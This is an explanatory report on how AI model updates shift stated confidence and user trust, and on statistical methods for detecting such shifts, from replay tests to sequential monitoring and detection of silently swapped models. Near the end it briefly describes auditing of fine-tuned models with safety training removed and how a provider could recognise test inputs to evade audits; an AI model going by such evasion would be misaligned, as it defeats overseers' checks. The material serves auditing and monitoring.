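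The AI was normally right 70% of the time. One group saw ten normal questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. Their bets averaged 5 cents and they judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group that saw only normal questions.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

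| Confident errors | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

Groups of about 30 to 40 people are too small for the exact order to mean much. But after five errors, people's judgement had almost recovered by the end, while their bets had not. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for each cent staked, so betting 1.5 cents less costs them about 1.2 cents per question. That is nearly all of the difference between the two groups' earnings, which were 5.3 and 4.0 cents per question. The lasting harm therefore came mostly from people being too cautious with an AI that had gone back to normal.

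The opposite mistake, five right answers with a confidence of 40% or less, reduced bets by a smaller amount. But it cost people almost as much money. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Distrust also carried over between mathematics and trivia. When the confident errors were all in one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

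The design may exaggerate the reaction to ordinary errors. On normal questions, wrong answers never had a confidence above 55%, so the five confident errors broke a consistent pattern. People used to an advisor that is wrong on 15% of its 85% forecasts might react less strongly to another confident error.

### Updates that improve the AI but worsen the team

An update can also change which questions the AI gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now follows its wrong predictions.

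In the experiment, online workers played a game in which they labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's recommendation or do the work themselves for no pay. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so accepting made money on average only if the recommendation had more than an 80% chance of being right. At first the AI was right exactly 80% of the time, so workers could expect to make money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

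Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the updated AI made errors only on a subset of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and these teams did better than teams with no update. For others, the update introduced errors on new kinds of object, and these teams did worse than teams with no update.

A worker who has learned to avoid all of the original model's errors accepts 80% of objects and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all of the updated model's errors, 15% of objects, fall among those the worker accepts. Earnings then drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object until the worker learns the new pattern. If the new errors are a subset of the old ones, the worker still earns 3.2 cents and can reach 3.4 by learning which objects the model now gets right.

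Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained old classifiers on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, for three tasks including predicting deaths in hospital. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although the larger training set raised AUROC every time. The lowest score partly reflects the choice of measure. If the old classifier was right on 70% of cases, a compatibility of 40% means that the new one was wrong on at least 42% of all cases. AUROC can still rise because it does not depend on the classifier's cut-off.

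Their remedy is an extra training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Compatibility improved at first with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. Language models have the same problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites work by Echterhoff and colleagues on "negative flips", cases that a new version gets wrong although it does better on average.

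A compatibility score would not reflect an update that changes only the AI's confidence. In the cut-off calculation, the AI could give the same answers before and after the update, so compatibility would be 100%, yet the user's success would still fall to 75%. A developer who wants to protect users' habits therefore has to compare both the AI's answers and its confidence before and after an update.

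### Telling users about an update

Users seem to be poor at noticing model updates on their own. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people search for matches to American Civil War portraits using one of two face-recognition models. Each person did eight searches and said after each one whether the model had changed since the last. They were right 49% of the time. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20.

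People rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they had. The new model found 76% of the correct matches, up from 54%, but the share of available matches that people identified rose only from 56% to 63%. The portraits changed from one search to the next, which made comparison difficult, and long-term users might notice more.

Telling users that a model has changed may not be enough either. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten experienced users of a photo-identification site who knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one. Over 100 photographs, they preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both for 19. The users developed conflicting theories about how the models differed, and one believed that the new model read text on the photographs. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that users need to know both that a model has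 changed and what is different about it.

Examples can help people judge an update if they show the right cases. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Some people compared the old and new versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent, while others compared them on the board where their scores differed most. When the update made the agent worse across a standard set of boards, 42.0% of the first group and 72.7% of the second recognised this.

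Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether a notice works. Similarly, Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that changing an AI's explanations during an update could alter people's trust and satisfaction, but did not affect how often they followed its recommendations.

A visible change of model may prompt people to start learning again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had grown repetitive with GPT-3.5 but became varied again with GPT-4, much like new users' phrasing. But these people chose to switch, and the logs do not show whether they reconsidered how much to trust the answers.

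Developers often tell users too little about model updates to prompt any relearning. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine model developers in *Silent Updates*. Eight published release notes, but most covered launches and prices, and few described changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. DeepSeek made ten releases under one model name over 19 months. At that rate, someone who received one forecast a week and needed 50 outcomes to learn the model's confidence would have gone through about six versions in those 50 weeks.

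Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to update their documentation whenever a model's behaviour on a large fixed set of prompts drifts past a threshold. Their examples of drift include changes in the content of replies and in how reliably a model follows a required format, but not changes in stated confidence. A rule based on capabilities would also miss a change in confidence that came without a change in accuracy.

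A notice about a change in confidence could give figures from the cut-off calculation. After that update, an answer marked 73% is exactly as likely to be right as one marked 50% was before. A user who knew this could move their cut-off at once instead of waiting for outcomes. None of these experiments tested such a notice, but the warning in the photograph experiment may have led people to overcorrect, which is a reason to give the actual figures.

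## Methods for detecting a shift

Developers, and companies that run their own models, can measure how much an update has changed an advisor's confidence by comparing the old and new versions directly. Users who can reach only the current version through a provider's interface must rely on weaker evidence.

### Replaying stored inputs

Comparing last month's advice with this month's is a poor test, because the questions and the news have changed along with the model. Frozen replay removes that problem. Fafuła used it to compare original and edited models, and similar steps work for any update:

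1. Store the complete input for each question, including the instructions, any documents or search results, and the sampling settings.
2. Run the old version on these inputs twice. The differences between the two runs show how much replies vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run the new version on the same inputs with the same settings.
4. Record four readings for each reply: whether the answer was right, the stated confidence, the number of words of doubt per 100 words, and the action the model recommended.
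5. Compare the versions question by question, one reading at a time.

A combined score could hide a shift, because the readings don't always move together. Fafuła's edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence than the original but repeated its decisions across five runs about as consistently. The tester should set the list of doubt words and any cut-offs before the run, since choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find an effect.

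The test needs two kinds of questions. Questions that are close to a coin flip, such as Fafuła's weekly stock calls, show a model's inclination because better knowledge cannot explain a change in its answers. They measure almost nothing about accuracy, so the tester also needs questions on which the old version shows real skill, preferably from the field where people use it. The outcomes of this second set should be more recent than both versions' training data, or the new version may score higher because it has seen the answers.

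A difference between two runs can also come from the software around the model, as with Fafuła's faulty chat template and mismatched compression. Fafuła checked the inputs token by token and compared digital fingerprints of the weight, tokenizer and template files. The edited Qwen came with a different template file, but the number of input tokens matched in all 1,080 cases, so the template change was harmless.

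If the new version is also more heavily compressed, the tester should compress the old version the same way and run that too. Comparing the two compressed versions isolates the effect of the new weights, and comparing the old version before and after compression isolates the effect of compression.

### A worked example with 400 questions

Suppose a developer gives the old and new versions of an advisor the same 400 questions with known answers. The old version gets 280 right and the new one 282. Average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average change is 0.20/√400 = 0.01, which gives a 95% interval of 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or 0.06 to 0.10. This interval is well above zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in confidence.

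For accuracy, the informative questions are those that only one version got right. The new version alone is right on n₁ = 24 and the old version alone on n₂ = 22, so accuracy changes by (24 − 22)/400 = 0.005. With N = 400, the standard error is

SE = √(n₁ + n₂ − (n₁ − n₂)²/N) / N = √(46 − 0.01) / 400 = 0.017

and the 95% interval runs from −0.028 to 0.038.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, gives p = 0.88. A developer who reports only "no significant change in accuracy" has not shown that accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a smaller test has 40 questions, and the old version alone is right on four and the new version alone on one. The p-value is 0.38, again far from significant, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.18 to 0.03, so accuracy could have dropped by 18 percentage points.

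The developer should instead choose a margin before the test, equal to the largest change in accuracy that would not matter in practice. The developer should conclude that accuracy held steady only if the whole interval lies within that margin in either direction. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. With a margin of 0.04, the 400-question result passes because its interval, from −0.028 to 0.038, lies between −0.04 and 0.04. The 40-question result correctly fails because its interval extends beyond that range.

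The margin also has to be smaller than the shift in confidence, or a real gain in accuracy could explain the shift. In this example, the ends of the two intervals most favourable to the new version are a rise of 0.06 in confidence and 0.038 in accuracy, so at least 0.022 of the rise in confidence is unexplained.

The example's result is a little lucky. If the two versions were equally accurate and disagreed this often, a 400-question test with a margin of 0.04 would pass only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about 750 questions, or about 3,000 with the stricter margin of 0.02 used earlier. A failed equivalence test therefore often means only that the test was too small. A shift in confidence is much easier to detect. About 50 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.08, and the test can be run before the outcomes are known.

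### Grouping related forecasts

These intervals assume that the 400 questions are independent. Forecasts for 20 stocks in the same week are not, because one piece of news can move them all and both versions may react to it in the same way across the whole group. If m questions in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 groups of 20 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the intervals become √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times as wide. The interval for confidence is then 0.05 to 0.11, still above zero. The interval for accuracy becomes −0.05 to 0.06 and no longer fits within the margin. A developer who ignored the groups would have declared accuracy unchanged on too little evidence.

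Testers seldom know the correlation, so they resample whole groups. Fafuła drew 18 weeks at random from the study's 18, allowing repeats, and recalculated each difference. The interval was the middle 95% of the results from 5,000 repetitions. With few groups, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so adding weeks helps more than adding stocks.

Repeated answers to the same question should not be counted as separate results. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the model GPT-OSS-120B questions about share prices five times each, and 95% of its answers were identical every time. Counting the five answers to each question separately would make the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

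### Correcting the stated confidence

Once outcomes are available, a simple equation can describe the miscalibration and correct it. Let c be the stated confidence and p the actual chance of being right:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(c/(1 − c))

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. With a slope of 1, a negative intercept means every stated confidence is too high. A slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme, so a stated 90% should be lower and a stated 10% higher.

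To correct a shifted model, the developer uses logistic regression to fit a and b to questions with known outcomes, then passes each new confidence through the equation. In the 400-question example, the new version's stated confidence averages 78%, but it is right 70.5% of the time. The log-odds of these figures are 1.27 and 0.87. If the slope is 1 and most confidences are close to the average, the intercept is about the second minus the first, which is −0.39 when calculated before rounding. The table shows the effect of this correction and of one for a model whose only fault is a slope of 0.6.

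| Stated confidence | Corrected, a = −0.39, b = 1 | Corrected, a = 0, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 56% |
| 78% | 71% | 68% |
| 90% | 86% | 79% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 94% |

The two corrections nearly agree at 78% but differ by 7 points at 90%, so the developer cannot tell from average confidence alone which one a model needs. The developer also needs enough outcomes. With 400 independent questions, the margin of error on the intercept is about ±0.21, small enough to distinguish −0.39 from zero. With 40 questions it is about ±0.68, and the correction could easily make the model's calibration worse. The developer can guard against this by testing the fitted equation on questions not used to fit it.

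Corrections like this worked well for the Metaculus forecasts and the small model's ratings described earlier. But a correction with a positive slope does not change the ranking of answers, so it cannot improve discrimination. If a model's stated confidence is 95% for every answer, the correction will lower it to, say, 70% for every answer. The correction also does not change the wording of the advice, so a reply that opens with "clearly" may still persuade people even when the number beside it has dropped.

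Retraining can also improve discrimination, but it may change the answers. Xie and colleagues cut calibration error by fine-tuning a model after reinforcement learning, but the effect on accuracy depended on the training examples. Accuracy was 92.5% before fine-tuning. It fell to 83.1% when they trained the model on the published solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose to 94.6% when they trained it on correct solutions it had written itself.

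### Lotteries with stated odds

If replay shows that a new version recommends risky ventures more often, lotteries with stated odds can help show whether its beliefs or its risk appetite changed. The developer gives both versions the same pairs of options, with equal average payoffs within each pair, and counts how often each version picks the riskier one.

Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, there are 70 where only the new version gambles and 30 where only the old version does. The share of gambles has risen by 0.10, and the earlier formula gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.15. If the new version instead recommends more ventures but chooses lotteries as before, a change in its beliefs is the more likely explanation. This is only suggestive, because risk appetite for money may not carry over to decisions about health or staffing.

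Random answers can look like a change in risk appetite. A cautious model that gambles on 20% of pairs will move towards 50% if an update makes it choose at random. To detect this, the tester should include some pairs in which one option is better in every respect, since any model that compares the options will choose it. The tester should also present each pair in both orders, in case the model favours whichever option comes first.

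A tester who compares fitted utility functions between versions should first check how well each function predicts held-out choices, since a change in a function that fits badly would mean little. Lotteries can also reveal differences that a questionnaire misses. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested had similar questionnaire scores under a neutral prompt, but their lottery choices fit different utility functions.

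### Consistency checks

Even when forecasts will not resolve for years, a tester can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that a merger will go through and that it will fail must add up to 100%, so a model that gives 60% and 50% must have at least one wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten such rules into tests. It measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A model failed a check if the violation was at least as bad as the one in the merger example. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on an event and its opposite more than half the time.

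They then asked whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. They tested eight models with different prompts on questions from prediction platforms and questions they generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation between consistency violations and Brier scores. A high correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
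|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The rules about conditional probabilities were by far the best guide to accuracy. One reason may be that a forecaster can easily satisfy the simpler rules without knowing anything. For example, a forecaster that always says 50% passes the checks on opposites and on rewording. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove violations of particular rules, it violated those rules less often, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

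Andrews and Sarkar test a whole set of related probabilities at once. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range, each in a separate session. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if it does not. A trader stakes bᵢ on each event, with negative stakes for bets against it and total stakes of at most 1. The measure of inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

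profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

In one case, GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could buy a $1 bet on each of the first two events for $0.7833 in total and sell a $1 bet on either happening for $0.8167. The payouts cancel out, which leaves a sure profit of 3.3 cents on three $1 bets, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent is also 1.1 points. It raises each of the first two probabilities by that amount and lowers the third by the same amount.

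Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a factor of almost 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The consistency test reliably distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. A consistency test is therefore a sensitive way to detect that two versions differ. It also works for events far in the future. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to daily returns two, five and ten years ahead.

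The result depends heavily on how the tester asks. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so the tester should ask each question in a separate session. Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less consistent. Mentioning the requester's gut feeling of 70% had one of the largest effects, and even mentioning having had coffee that morning had a measurable effect. The tester should therefore use the same wording for both versions.

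### Why a consistent forecaster can still be overconfident

Probabilities can be consistent with one another without being calibrated, that is, without matching how often events occur. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome is perfectly consistent, however absurd the outcome.

A less extreme case shows how an overconfident shift can escape notice. Suppose the true chances of four outcomes are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. An update makes the model square these numbers and rescale them to add up to 100%, which gives 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If the model derives every other probability by adding these up, no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against it. But the model now gives the most likely outcome a 53% chance, when it still happens only 40% of the time.

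Other overconfident shifts break only some of the rules. Suppose the model starts with P(A) = 70%, P(B if A) = 70% and P(A and B) = 49%, which are consistent. An update then multiplies the log-odds of every answer by 1.5, so that 70% becomes 78% and 49% becomes 48.5%. The model still passes the check on opposites, because P(not A) has fallen from 30% to 22%, which adds up to 100% with the new P(A). It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, far above the 0.485 it now gives for P(A and B). A developer who relies on one consistency check should therefore choose the conditional one, though passing it does not show that the model is calibrated.

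### Monitoring after release

A replay before release is a single planned comparison. After release, a team may check its figures every day and act as soon as something looks wrong. If an ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at one look, each further look raises the overall chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a standard test after each new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In simulations for *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), standard tests erred in about 3.5% of runs with one planned look, but in 30% or 51%, depending on the test, under continuous monitoring.

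Sequential tests limit the risk of a false alarm, however often the tester checks, by treating evidence as winnings from bets. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a tester who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. If the assumption is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore keep checking and raise the alarm if the money reaches $20.

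Suppose the new version states 78% on every forecast, but the tester suspects it is right only 70% of the time and bets $1 against the stated figure. Each right forecast multiplies the money by 0.70/0.78 = 0.90, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.30/0.22 = 1.36. If 78% is correct, the average multiplier is 0.78 × (0.70/0.78) + 0.22 × (0.30/0.22) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true figure is 70%, the money grows by about 1.7% per forecast on a logarithmic scale and reaches $20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, after roughly 170 outcomes. A team that wants a 1% rate has to wait until the money reaches $100, which takes about 270 outcomes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring.

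A business that gets one outcome a week would need more than three years to collect 170, so outcomes are too slow a signal on their own. Stated confidence is available immediately, so regularly replaying stored questions gives a better warning. Sequential tests allow the business to check results at any time, but they require stronger evidence than a single planned test. This drawback was modest in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), where the stricter threshold left one additional comparison out of nine undecided on MMLU-Pro.

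Forecasts that overlap in time need extra care. If a model makes a three-month forecast every month, the tester must bet on each forecast before learning how the previous two turned out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed betting tests for calibration and applied them to weather forecasts. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) adapted these tests to longer horizons by basing each bet only on outcomes known at the time of the forecast.

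A monitor can also adapt to the fault it should detect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes one that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, so after a shift it gradually treats the new behaviour as normal and the signal fades. Comparing each version's replies with a fixed set of stored replies avoids this.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test for changes in any behaviour that a tester can score from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from past replies to tell two versions of a model apart, then bets on the next batch. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and tested for changes in the toxicity of their replies. With up to 2,000 replies, the test caught nearly 80% of even the smallest changes to Llama 3, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. It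 detected larger changes with only hundreds of prompts. The method should also work for stated confidence, which is already a score from 0 to 1, but Richter and colleagues tried it only on toxicity and translation quality.

Their test also lets the user set a tolerance for small changes, but this differs from the margin in an equivalence test. The test starts from the assumption that the change is within the tolerance and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the change exceeds it. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that the change is within the tolerance.

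If a second language model rates how doubtful each reply sounds, an update to that rater could look like a shift in the advisor. Li's remedy is to have the rater regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that humans have also rated. The advisor has no influence on these examples, so only a change in the rater can move their scores. Li's monitor detected a real change of rater in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the advisor. When Li gave the rater a stricter prompt, the monitor identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Counting words of doubt from a fixed list avoids this problem entirely, though it may miss subtler hedging.

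### Detecting silent changes

All this assumes that the tester knows when a model has changed, but providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked whether the codes OpenAI uses to identify a system's configuration reveal such changes. Over two months, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names and recorded the code attached to each reply. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, even when it included a date that customers might take as a promise of stability. No code accounted for more than 19% of any name's replies. Many of the codes may reflect different hardware or software rather than different weights, so an alarm on every new code would be useless.

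A model's replies are a better guide to whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. On slightly altered versions of five small models, it separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

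The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as served by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, but no provider confirmed any of them. None of the suspected changes were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that most changes in OpenAI's configuration codes have little effect on the replies, although the two studies cover different months.

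*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. The method uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Even when sampling randomness is set to its minimum, the model alternates between the two, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Five such inputs with three replies each gave an AUROC of 0.90 and cost about $2 a year, while the best rival method at that price scored 0.61. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The provider's public change log confirmed one of these, in which a different model had replaced the original.

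Both methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may be far too small to affect anyone's advice, and neither shows whether confidence has changed. They take few resources to run and work best for deciding when to do a replay. The old version may be gone by then, so a user should store its replies as well as the inputs in advance.

Honest providers also adjust settings such as the randomness of sampling, and a sensitive test can mistake this for a new model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where only some requests go to a different model. It first adjusts for any change in randomness that affects all the replies, then counts the replies that still look improbable for the claimed model. For open models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's replies with those of an authentic copy on the tester's own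 computer. This test can detect compressed or fine-tuned substitutes.

A provider determined to hide a change could learn to recognise the test inputs and treat them differently. Zhu and colleagues make this harder by using queries that are difficult to distinguish from ordinary use. Ristea and Mavroudis consider secure hardware a firmer solution. The hardware would sign each reply with proof of the exact configuration that produced it, but providers would have to cooperate, and the systems needed to do this at commercial scale do not yet exist.
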